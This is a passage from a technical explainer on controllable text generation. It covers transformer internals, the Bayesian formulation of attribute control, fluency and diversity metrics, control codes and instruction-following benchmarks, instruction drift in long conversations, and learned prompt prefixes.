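# Controlling attributes of generated text at the input, in the hidden states and at decoding

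## How a language model generates text and where control can enter

Controllable text generation is the task of making a language model write text that has a chosen property, called an attribute, such as a positive sentiment, a certain topic, a polite tone or a valid file format. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), sets out two separate requirements. The text must have the attribute, and it must stay fluent, helpful and varied. A model can meet one requirement and miss the other. The survey gives the example of a reply to someone who wants advice on growing tomatoes, "Tomatoes need sun water good grow," which keeps to the topic but is barely English.

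A developer can train a model to produce text with a given attribute, but training a large model is expensive, and each new attribute may require more training. The developer can instead leave the model's weights (the numbers set during training) unchanged and intervene while the model generates text. The three control points for such an intervention are the input, the hidden states and decoding.

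### One generation step

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It writes from left to right. The probability of a whole text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

$$p(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

To generate text, the model computes one factor of this product, a sampling rule picks a token, and the process repeats. Suppose the text so far is "The soup was", with one token per word.

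Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation as a series of additions to one vector per token. This description is useful here because some control methods also add to these vectors.

The model begins by looking up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. Call the vector for token $i$ at this stage $h_i^{(0)}$. It then passes through a stack of $L$ layers, each made of an attention block and a feed-forward network. The attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value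 flows to the first:

$$a_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),\qquad \text{head}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j W_O$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a matrix that brings the result back to the size of $h_i$. The condition $j \le i$ means that a token receives information only from itself and from earlier tokens. In the example, a head at "was" might put most of its weight on "soup". The feed-forward network (FFN) then works on each token separately, with one matrix, a non-linear function and a second matrix. The layer adds both results to the vector it started from:

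$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}=h_i^{(\ell-1)}+\sum_{\text{heads}}\text{head}_i,\qquad h_i^{(\ell)}=\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}+\operatorname{FFN}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

(These formulas omit the rescaling that models apply to the vector before each block.) The vector $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$. Each layer adds to this vector instead of replacing it, so researchers also call the running sum the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the stream is the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate across layers and positions. A vector added to the stream at one layer therefore becomes part of the input to every later component.

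After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of the final token, "was", by an unembedding matrix $W_U$. The result is one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits $z_w$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p(w \mid x_{<t})=\frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{w'}e^{z_{w'}}}$$

Let the vocabulary contain only four possible continuations, with logits of 1.10 for "delicious", 1.39 for "fine", 0.69 for "cold" and 0 for "awful". Their exponentials are close to 3, 4, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, so the probabilities are:

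| Next token after "The soup was" | Probability |
|---|---|
| delicious | 0.30 |
| fine | 0.40 |
| cold | 0.20 |
| awful | 0.10 |

The wanted attribute is positive sentiment, and this example will serve for every method that follows.

A forward pass is one run from input tokens to logits. A decoding method then chooses the next token. Always taking the most probable token gives "fine", while sampling according to the probabilities gives "fine" 40% of the time and "awful" 10% of the time. Top-k sampling, a common compromise, draws only from the k most probable tokens. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

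The next step does not have to repeat all of this work. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that the new attention output depends on the keys and values of all tokens, but only on the newest token's query. The earlier tokens' keys and values have not changed, so the software stores them in the key-value cache. The model fills this cache once for the whole prompt. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of the technique, describes how the model then appends one key and one value per head in each layer for each new token. A prompt of $S$ tokens and a reply of $T$ tokens leave $S+T$ positions in the cache, and every new token attends to all positions before it. An instruction of 200 tokens therefore takes up a little memory and adds a little attention computation at each later step.

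The cache matters for control as well as for speed. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) points out that future predictions depend on the past only through these stored keys and values. Changing them changes how the earlier text affects what follows, even though the earlier words stay the same.

### Control as sampling from a conditional distribution

An uncontrolled model samples from $p(x)$, the distribution of texts it learned in training. With an attribute $a$, the aim is to sample from $p(x \mid a)$, the distribution of texts given that they have the attribute. Bayes' rule connects the two:

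$$p(x \mid a)\;\propto\; p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$$

The first factor is the language model. The second is the probability that a given text has the attribute. A classifier or small language model that estimates this probability is called an attribute model. The first factor makes quality part of the aim. A text such as "delicious delicious delicious" is strongly positive but still gets a low score because it is very unlikely under $p(x)$.

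Since the model writes token by token, control needs the same relation for a single step. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, give it as

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a)\;\propto\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\;p(a \mid x_{\le t})$$

The right-hand side omits the factor $1/p(a \mid x_{<t})$, which is the same for every candidate token and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. In the soup example, "fine" initially has a probability of 0.40 and "delicious" 0.30. "Delicious" becomes the more probable token if a text that continues with it is more than 4/3 times as likely to turn out positive as one that continues with "fine".

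The term $p(a \mid x_{\le t})$ is the probability that the finished text will have attribute $a$, given only its beginning. A review that opens with "The soup was awful" can still be positive overall if it goes on to praise the waiter who replaced the soup and the rest of the dinner. If $a$ is positive sentiment, exact sampling from $p(x \mid a)$ would therefore make "awful" rarer without ruling it out. An attribute model that scores only the words so far will score such openings too low, while one that predicts the attribute of the finished text has a harder task to learn.

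One can sample from $p(x \mid a)$ without access to the model's interior by generating complete texts and keeping only those that have the attribute. Yang and Klein note that this method, called rejection sampling, may be highly inefficient. When Dathathri and colleagues had people judge texts from an uncontrolled GPT-2 (OpenAI's language model of 2019) against seven topics, 11.1% were on the target topic. At that rate, one usable text takes about nine attempts, and a text with two independent attributes of the same rarity would take about eighty. Most control methods are designed to approximate the same distribution while discarding fewer texts.

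### The three control points

At the input, a method changes what the model starts from. It can put words before the text, as in "Write an enthusiastic restaurant review. The soup was", or trained vectors that correspond to no words. The forward pass then runs as usual. The method needs no separate estimate of $p(a \mid x)$ because it relies on the model having learned which texts tend to follow such an opening. Using words requires only the ability to send text to the model, whereas using trained vectors requires a way to feed vectors in.

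A method that acts on the hidden states changes $h_i^{(\ell)}$ at some layer, or the keys and values in the cache, during the forward pass. In the example, it might add a vector associated with praise to the hidden state of "was" at a middle layer. The later layers compute with the altered state, which shifts the logits. They also write altered keys and values into the cache, so the change affects later tokens even if the method changes the hidden state of only this one. Such methods require access to the model's internal computation.

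A decoding method acts after the forward pass, on the four probabilities in the table. It can raise "delicious" and lower "awful", set "awful" to zero, or generate several continuations and select among them. It doesn't change the hidden states behind the current step, and it affects later steps only through the chosen token. Changing the probabilities requires access only to the logits, and selecting among finished texts can be done without that access.

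A control point is where a method acts, but the method's effects spread further. A prompt, for example, also changes the hidden states through the cache. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) uses this to describe prompting as a change to hidden states that is strong at some tokens and almost absent at others. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats both prompting and steering as Bayesian updates, in which examples in the prompt act as evidence and a vector added to the hidden states changes the prior. The division into input, hidden states and decoding is still useful in practice because the control point determines what access a method needs and much of the resources it uses.

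### The five-module scheme

An earlier, widely cited survey, *Exploring Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (Prabhumoye, Black and Salakhutdinov, 2020), sorted the methods of its time by which of five parts of the generation process they modify. Most of those methods used recurrent neural networks, which carry a single hidden state from step to step. At step $t$, such a network applies a fixed set of operations $G$ to the previous state $h_{t-1}$ and the embedding $x_t$ of the latest word, producing an output $o_t$ from which it predicts the next word. A second network, the encoder, usually supplies the initial state $h_0$.

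| Module | In a recurrent network | Nearest equivalent in a transformer | Control point |
|---|---|---|---|
| External input | Initial state $h_0$ | Cached keys and values of the prompt | Input |
| Sequential input | Embedding $x_t$ at each step | Embedding of the newest token | Input |
| Generator operations | The computations $G$ | Attention and feed-forward layers | Hidden states |
| Output | The vector $o_t$ before projection onto the vocabulary | Last hidden state and, by extension, the logits | Hidden states or decoding |
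| Training objective | Loss function | Loss function | None |

The first two rows fit transformers least well. In a recurrent network, setting the initial state and feeding in a word are different operations, and a method can do either one alone. A transformer that only continues text has no initial state to set. An instruction such as "Write an enthusiastic restaurant review" goes in as ordinary tokens, each with its own embedding, which makes it sequential input. But by the time the model writes its first word, the instruction is also cached context, which serves the same purpose as $h_0$, so it belongs to both modules. The cache keeps a separate entry for each token of the instruction, whereas a recurrent network overwrites its state at every step, so the instruction does not fade in the same way.

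The category of generator operations is also hard to apply to transformers. Methods for recurrent networks built the attribute into the network's parameters. For example, one image-captioning model that Prabhumoye and colleagues describe had a separate set of matrices for each style. Adding a fixed vector to a transformer's hidden states changes no matrix, but it is algebraically the same as giving the layer an extra constant term, so it can be classed as a change to either the operations or the data they work on. The scheme lists attention under output because recurrent models used it to look back at the source text just before predicting a word, but in a transformer attention is part of every layer.

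Surveys can classify the same method differently for this reason. Prabhumoye and colleagues list the method of Dathathri and colleagues under generator operations. *How to Control Sentiment in Text Generation* (Lorandi and Belz, 2023), a survey of 19 papers, lists it under modification of the token distribution. The method changes the token distribution by altering the cached keys and values, so by control point it belongs to the hidden states.

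Prabhumoye and colleagues' scheme has no separate module for decoding. They discuss top-k sampling and similar strategies under the training objective, while noting that these are not training losses. Goel, Hira and colleagues (2023) later extended the scheme to seven modules, including one for decoding strategies.

The training objective affects generation only through the weights, so it is not a control point at generation time. During training, a loss function compares the model's prediction with a reference text, and training uses the difference to adjust the weights. During generation, there is no reference text and the weights no longer change. The objective can prepare a model for control, for example by teaching it to respond to a label placed before the text, but a person who then wants a positive review exerts control at the input, by choosing the label. A method may also compute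 a loss from an attribute model during generation and use it to adjust the hidden states, in which case control enters at the hidden states.

### How researchers measure control

*Control accuracy* is the share of outputs that a judge finds to have the wanted attribute, and it depends heavily on the judge. Dathathri and colleagues had both people and an automatic classifier assess the sentiment of texts from the uncontrolled GPT-2, with positive sentiment as the target for half the texts and negative for the other half. People found the target sentiment in 19.3% of the texts and the classifier in 52.2%. The likely reason is that a classifier with two labels has to pick one even for a text with no sentiment, and will be right about half the time, while people could answer "neither". An accuracy of 60% from such a classifier is thus a small improvement over no control. A further precaution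 is to score the texts with a different classifier from the one that guided them. Dathathri and colleagues trained the two on different sets of film reviews. Comparing accuracy across papers is harder still. Lorandi and Belz found six methods that were tested with the same opening phrases, but each had its own classifier.

*Fluency* is how natural the text reads. People can rate it, usually on a scale of 1 to 5, but ratings are slow and expensive, and most papers also report *perplexity*. This is a number that a second language model computes from the probabilities it gives to the $N$ tokens of the finished text:

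$$\operatorname{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Texts with lower perplexity count as more fluent. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that at a perplexity of k, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among k equally likely options. If the scoring model had the soup probabilities from above, the single word "fine" would have a perplexity of 1/0.40 = 2.5, "delicious" 3.3 and "awful" 10, although all three make equally good English. Perplexity measures how expected a text is, so a fluent text can have high perplexity, and a text that isn't fluent can have low perplexity.

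A language model can assign a low probability to good text. Yang and Klein had models complete rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets and scored the results with GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2. Lines from plain GPT-2 had an average perplexity of 44.3, compared with 333.8 for Shakespeare's own lines. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain why such results are to be expected in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* The probability of a sentence depends on how likely people are to express its message as well as on whether it is grammatical. "Cordelia went to the store" is less probable than "He went to the store" only because few people are called Cordelia. In another of their examples, GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", since people seldom write about several moons.

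This is a systematic problem for controlled text, because control moves the model away from what it would most probably have written. *Look It Up* (2026) gives a clear example from watermarking, which marks a text as machine-made by adding a small bias to the logits. The bias raised median perplexity from 4.22 to 9.58. The paper calls this increase expected and reports it only because doing so is customary in the field. A control method that biases logits will also raise perplexity somewhat, whether or not readers notice any harm.

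Bad or bland text can also have low perplexity. *RangeSWA* (2026) warns that low perplexity may come from heavy repetition. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of personal narratives written by people, before and after three AI systems rewrote them. Perplexity fell with all three systems, and GPT-5.4 lowered it the most, from 22.8 to 17.7. If perplexity were taken as a measure of fluency, the human originals would rank as the least fluent texts in the comparison.

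One correction is the *syntactic log-odds ratio*, or SLOR. Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, define it for a sentence $S$ of $|S|$ tokens as

$$\operatorname{SLOR}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\big(\ln p_M(S)-\ln p_u(S)\big)$$

where $p_M(S)$ is the language model's probability for the sentence and $p_u(S)$ is the product of the frequencies of its tokens taken singly. Higher is better. Their illustration is the pair "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". The second sentence gets the lower probability because "Tuvalu" is a rare word, and subtracting $\ln p_u$ cancels that disadvantage.

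Kann and colleagues tested the measures on 2,955 shortened sentences and paragraphs from four automatic systems, each with three to five human ratings. The correlation with those ratings was 0.325 for perplexity and 0.454 for SLOR. The average log-probability alone, which contains the same information as perplexity without the exponential, reached 0.403. Roughly half of the improvement therefore comes from preventing a few huge values from dominating, not from the correction for rare words. A correlation of 0.454 is still modest, although the raters did not agree closely with one another either. SLOR also does not solve one of the problems that Hu and colleagues describe, since a sentence of common words can still carry an improbable message.

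*Distinct n-grams* measure variety, and catch the repetition that perplexity rewards. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. In the version that Yang and Klein use,

$$\text{Dist-}n=\frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams in all samples}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

and papers usually give it for n = 1, 2 and 3. "The soup was good and the soup was hot" has nine words, six of them different, so its Dist-1 is 0.67. The value falls as the pool of samples grows, because common words recur, and so it permits comparison only between pools of similar size. It is also blind to sense: random words would score very well.

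*Capability loss* is the drop in a model's score on unrelated tasks while the control is active:

$$\text{capability loss}=\text{score without control}-\text{score with control}$$

A method can produce cheerful, fluent reviews and still make the model worse at arithmetic. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) checks for this with MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), SuperGLUE (language understanding), MATH (mathematics problems) and IFEval (following instructions exactly), and plots the loss against how strongly the wanted concept appears in the text. Both measurements are needed because a method that does nothing has no capability loss. The loss also depends on whether a method leaves alone the inputs that need no control. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering a model towards honesty kept its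 MMLU score within about three points of normal, while another lowered it by 16 points because it also intervened on neutral questions.

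## Control codes and written instructions

The most direct way to sample from $p(x \mid a)$ is to train a model on that distribution. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, did this at the software company Salesforce with a transformer of 1.63 billion weights, the largest publicly released language model of its day. Before each training text they placed a control code, which is a label such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews, Horror or Legal. The model then learned to predict every token from the earlier tokens and the code $c$:

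$$p(x \mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)$$

The architecture and the loss function are those of an ordinary language model. The code is simply the first token of each sequence.

The labels took little work to produce, because Keskar and colleagues used information that already came with the text, such as the collection it belonged to, the star rating of an Amazon review or the web address of a page. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a story with a scream and a spider after the Horror code, and praise for a kitchen tool after the Reviews code. Web addresses allowed finer control. When the team made up a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, the model wrote about Bush and Blair if the address contained the year 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018.

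A CTRL user who wants a positive review of the soup types "Reviews Rating: 5.0" before "The soup was". Generation takes one forward pass per token and needs no attribute model. Bayes' rule can also turn the language model into a classifier, since $p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\,p(c)$ for a control code $c$ and text $x$. Keskar and colleagues used this to rank sources by how closely a given sentence resembled them.

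The drawback is that training fixes the list of codes. *Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021) argues that such models need a dataset already labelled with the wanted features, and can then use only the codes in it. CTRL took about two weeks to train on 256 cores of Google's AI chips. Adding a code for politeness would have required texts labelled for politeness and more training.

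A code also represents a body of text rather than a single attribute. The model learned "Rating: 5.0" from Amazon reviews, so the code brings in online shopping vocabulary as well as positive sentiment, and one of the paper's samples praises a hair product. It is hard to judge how reliably the codes work because the paper demonstrates them with sample texts and reports no control accuracy.

Some codes combined in ways not found in the training data. The code for a politics forum followed by a French title produced a political post in French, although Keskar and colleagues found no such example in the data. But they thought ordinary prompts could give only "a rough guide or starting point" for the text. Later training methods gave ordinary prompts more control over it.

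### From codes to instructions

A model trained only to continue text may respond to "Write an enthusiastic restaurant review" with another writing exercise, since textbooks often list such exercises together. Instruction tuning trains the model further on instructions paired with responses that follow them. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer et al., 2026) traces how this training developed. Early work used written example responses, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from people's preferences between responses. More recent work also uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a short program checks whether the response meets a constraint, such as a word limit, and rewards the model if it does.

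Formally this is still $p(x \mid c)$, but $c$ can now be any text. CTRL had to learn each code from the texts that carried it. Before instruction tuning, a model already associates the word "enthusiastic" with enthusiastic writing, because its training data contained many examples of both. It then has to learn from instruction tuning that the words of a request determine the properties of the response. Once it has learned this from enough different instructions, a user can ask for an attribute that instruction tuning never covered.

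How well this generalises depends on how varied the training is. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested it with two benchmarks. The older one, IFEval, has 25 types of checkable constraint, and many developers train on similar ones. Some models with only two billion weights scored above 80% on it. Their own benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench because they had partly learned the familiar constraints rather than the general skill.

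Reinforcement learning on a wider range of constraints raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench and from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval. Training with five or six constraints per request worked better than training with fewer, even though the test requests had at most three.

The same training lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat responses, from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues illustrate the likely reason with a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. Nobody can write a good recipe under that rule. Many models prioritize the recipe, while models trained on checkable constraints tend to prioritize the rule.

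Written control commonly takes three forms. The first is an instruction in the user's message. The second is the system prompt, a text that a developer places at the start of a conversation to apply to every reply, such as "Always reply in French." The third is few-shot prompting, which puts examples before the text the model is to continue, such as two or three enthusiastic reviews before "The soup was". Examples can convey an attribute that is hard to name, such as a company's house style. Like CTRL's codes, they also convey their other properties, so three reviews of Italian restaurants will make mentions of pasta more likely.

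### How often models meet written constraints

Written instructions have a large effect. *DIAL* (2026) ran the 541 requests of IFEval with and without their constraints. Google's Gemma-2-9B met all the constraints of a request 9.6% of the time when the prompt left them out and 72.8% of the time when it included them. For five other small models, the rate rose from between 8.5% and 10.0% to between 53.4% and 83.4%.

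Scores on IFBench have also risen since 2025. Grok 4.3 ranks first on Artificial Analysis' public *IFBench Benchmark* ranking with 83.3%, so even the best model listed fails about one time in six on constraints that a short program can check.

Harder tests combine constraints. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads one to three constraints from IFBench over conversations of four to ten user turns, and counts a task as passed only if the final response meets all of them. It includes only tasks that a strong model solved at least once in eight attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 48.4% of the 1,245 tasks, and the 14 models tested averaged 25.1%. The newest generation of models was not tested. For most models, the pass rate with three constraints was about a third of the rate with one.

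That loss is large, but smaller than it would be if the constraints failed independently. A model that meets a single constraint 41% of the time would then meet three together only 7% of the time ($0.41^3$), rather than about 14% (a third of 41%). Part of the difference may arise because task selection removed combinations too hard for the strong model.

A second set of 1,471 tasks covers attributes that no program can check, such as tone and audience, and language models judge the responses. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first, but it had also written the tasks and was one of the three judges, and the set included only tasks it had solved. Its lead is therefore weak evidence of better control. Replacing one judge with another changed a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly affected the ranking.

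The scope of a constraint matters too. Goldstein and colleagues asked models to write documents with constraints that applied either to a single section ("this section in German") or to the whole text. The score is the weighted share of constraints met, averaged over tasks:

| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
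| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strong models did worse on whole-text constraints even though those tasks contained far fewer constraints. GPT-5.5 is better than GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, at following constraints on sections, but the two score the same in the last column. The scores are approximate because a language model judged some of the constraints and agreed only moderately with people (an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement).

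### Degrees of an attribute, and two attributes at once

The benchmarks above test whether a constraint holds, but users often want a certain amount of an attribute such as tone or humour. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a prompt can set that amount, and whether it still can when it also sets a second attribute.

They defined five levels, from 0 (absent) to 4 (as strong as possible), for six attributes in three pairs: humour and persuasiveness, clarity and politeness, formality and assertiveness. The pairs were chosen so that a writer could in principle vary one without the other. Three models of 11 to 14 billion weights wrote arguments, stories and descriptions of structured data, with 75 test items for each task. For every item a model wrote one version per level. GPT-4.1 then compared the versions two at a time, in both orders, and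 judged which had more of the attribute. Adding up the results gave a ranking of the five versions, which Labroo and colleagues compared with the intended order by Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, this is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the intended and the judged rank of version $i$, and $n=5$. A perfect order gives 1, one swap of neighbouring levels gives 0.9, and a random order gives 0 on average.

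In the two-attribute tests, the second attribute either stayed at one level across the five versions or took a random level in each. The results for humour and persuasiveness in stories were:

| Attribute measured | Second attribute | Llama 3.2-11B | Gemma 3-12B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | none | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Humour | persuasiveness, fixed | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Humour | persuasiveness, random | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
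| Persuasiveness | none | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Persuasiveness | humour, fixed | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Persuasiveness | humour, random | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

When controlling one attribute, all three models mostly got the order right. Adding a second attribute disrupted Llama's control badly, Gemma's noticeably and Qwen's only a little. For formality and assertiveness, Qwen's correlation never fell below 0.75 in any task. The paper's title therefore exaggerates, because interference was common but its size depended heavily on the model. Labroo and colleagues did not test models above 14 billion weights, so it is unclear how much interference remains in the largest models.

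Clarity was hard to control even on its own. In arguments, the correlation for clarity was −0.02 for Llama and 0.52 for Gemma, and adding politeness lowered Gemma's to 0.02. One plausible reason is that these models write clearly by default, so asking for low clarity has little effect and the five versions barely differ.

A high correlation also does not make the levels a calibrated scale. If a judge rated the enthusiasm of five reviews at 61, 62, 63, 64 and 65 out of 100, the correlation would be 1, although a reader could hardly tell the reviews apart. And because the ranking compares only versions of the same item, level 2 on one topic may be funnier than level 4 on another. This may explain why *DIAL* found no fine-grained control when it prompted Gemma-2-9B to follow an instruction at a stated level between 0 and 2. The models and attributes also differed, so the two findings don't contradict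 each other.

Words such as "slightly" are no more exact than numbers. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes users who go back and forth between "more concise" and "not that concise" until the text is about right. Its interface turns such phrases into sliders, and 12 participants reached a target style more precisely with it than with wording alone. The sliders change next-token probabilities, though, so the improvement came from adding control at decoding.

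### Long conversations and old habits

A system prompt is supposed to hold for a whole conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. One might be told to be very joyful and the other to reply in French. In each of eight rounds, the researchers replaced the latest message to the second chatbot with a test question, and a short program scored the answer, here by the probability that it was in French.

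Over 200 such conversations, Llama 2 with 70 billion weights followed its own system prompt less and less and began to follow its partner's. Bigelow and colleagues propose that examples in a prompt act as evidence about the text to come. If so, this shift is expected, because every joyful message from the partner is another example of joyful text.

Li and colleagues looked for a cause in the attention weights. For the token at position $t$, they added up the weight that one attention head gives to the $|s|$ tokens of the system prompt:

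$$\pi(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{|s|}a_{tj}$$

If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, a system prompt of $|s|$ tokens would get a share of $|s|/t$ at position $t$. For a 50-token prompt, that is half the attention at position 100 and 2% at position 2,500. But in a smaller Llama 2, the share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and fell sharply from one turn to the next, so the growing length of the text cannot be the whole explanation. Artificially raising the attention to the system prompt made the model follow it for longer. This supports a causal role for attention, which the joint decline of attention and adherence doesn't prove by itself.

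Later studies found the same decline in other models, according to the summary in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). In the longest test, *SEQUOR* (2026), Canaverde, Alves and colleagues ran 50-turn conversations with 11 models, mostly small or medium-sized ones with open weights. They took their constraints from real chats and removed any that models tend to meet without being asked. The remaining constraints include "Don't use any pronouns" and "All responses must be snarky".

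Average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last when the user gave one constraint at the start, by 38% with three constraints at the start, and by 63% when the user added the three one at a time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model tested, lost up to 12% with one constraint, but 25% and 40% in the two harder settings. When the user replaced the old constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to its initial level and then fell faster than before. The models could therefore still follow new instructions late in a conversation, but they followed an instruction less reliably as it got older.

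Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found no effect of conversation length between four and ten turns, and models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones. Ten turns may be too few for newer models to show the decline that Llama 2 showed within eight rounds. The tests also differ in who wrote the earlier replies. In *ComplexIF* a strong model wrote them in advance, whereas in *SEQUOR* each model continued from its own replies, so a reply that breaks the constraint stays in the context as an example of how to answer.

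The decline may also level off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured at each turn the divergence $D_t$ between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a reference for behaviour that keeps to the original goal. They then fitted a line to the changes from turn to turn:

$$D_{t+1}-D_t = a + b\,D_t,\qquad D^{*}=-\frac{a}{b}$$

A negative $b$ means that the divergence tends to fall after reaching high values, so it settles around $D^{*}$. Random fluctuation around a fixed average would also make $b$ negative, so the fit is stronger evidence against runaway growth than for a force that pulls the model back. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 helped somewhat, lowering $D^{*}$ for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 from 20.4 to 17.6. The conversations lasted only about ten turns, and the 50-turn results of Canaverde and colleagues suggest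 that a slower decline can follow.

When an instruction loses its effect, the model usually returns to its default behaviour. In an example from *CoReflect* (2026), a user asks for results in a table. The model complies at first but later goes back to ordinary sentences, although the content stays correct. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a user who wants every reply to begin with the letter r. An unmodified model did this in turn 1 but not in turns 4 and 10. A version that put the instruction back into the context at each turn also failed in turn 4 but succeeded in turn 10. Almost nothing in ordinary text favours replies that begin with r, so this behaviour depends on the instruction alone. A request for polite replies is easier to follow because most chatbots are polite anyway.

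### Why a prompt gives no guarantee and no calibrated dial

A prompt acts on the output only through the forward pass, and the softmax function gives every token a probability above zero. In the soup example, the instruction to write an enthusiastic review might lower the probability of "awful" from 0.10 to 0.01, but it can't lower it to zero. Small risks add up over a long text. If each of 200 tokens has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule, the chance that the whole text follows the rule is $0.999^{200}$, or about 82%. This may be one reason strong models have more trouble with constraints on a whole document than on one section.

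Written instructions lack a calibrated scale for a different reason. The 3 in "humour level 3 out of 4" is a token like any other, and its effect depends on how such numbers were used in the training text. CTRL's star ratings had a fixed meaning because thousands of reviewers had used the same five-point scale. No comparable body of text links numbers to levels of humour.

Rewording an instruction can help, but the effect is hard to predict. Keskar and colleagues found that CTRL linked "Global warming is a lie" to different sources depending on whether the sentence ended with a full stop. Current models are less fragile, but Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 extension of IFEval in which changing the prompts lowered existing models' scores by differing amounts. A user who finds a good wording for one model may have to search again for the next. Training can automate this search by optimising vectors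 in place of the words.

Some changes to the prompt have more dependable effects. Assigning constraints to particular sections works well with strong models, and repeating an instruction partly offsets the fading of its effect. Letting the model reason before it answers raised the pass rate of Qwen3.5 27B on *ComplexIF* from 22.3% to 37.6%. Examples can also show the intended degree of an attribute more clearly than words can. For instance, three mildly funny reviews show how funny "mildly" means. The benchmarks above state their constraints only in words, so they don't measure how much examples would help.

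A numerical scale has a stable meaning for a model only if the training data contain that scale. Labroo and colleagues point to SteerLM, a 2023 method that fine-tunes a model on texts labelled with attribute values, so that a user can ask for a positivity of 7 out of 10. The calibration is good, but each scale requires labelled data and additional training, as CTRL's codes did.

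## Learned vectors placed before the text

A developer can train vectors, which can take any value, instead of searching for a good wording. The developer collects texts with the wanted attribute, places a few vectors before them, and adjusts the vectors until the model predicts the texts well. The model's weights stay frozen. The trained vectors form a learned prefix, and each attribute has its own.

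### Prompt tuning and prefix-tuning

*Prompt tuning* trains vectors only at the embedding layer. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026), which applies the method to reinforcement learning, writes the model's new starting sequence as

$$[e_1,\dots,e_m,\operatorname{Emb}(x_1),\dots,\operatorname{Emb}(x_L)]$$

The vectors $e_1$ to $e_m$ have the same length as word embeddings. They can start as the embeddings of real words, such as "Write an enthusiastic review", and training then moves them to values that don't match any word. The layers above process them like any other token embeddings.

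*Prefix-tuning*, which Li and Liang introduced in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), trains a key and a value for every prefix position at every layer. The model computes nothing for these positions, and the tokens of the text attend to the trained keys and values.

Both methods use the ordinary language-model loss. For an input $x$ and a wanted text $y$, training minimises

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\ln p_\phi(y_t \mid P_\theta, x, y_{<t})$$

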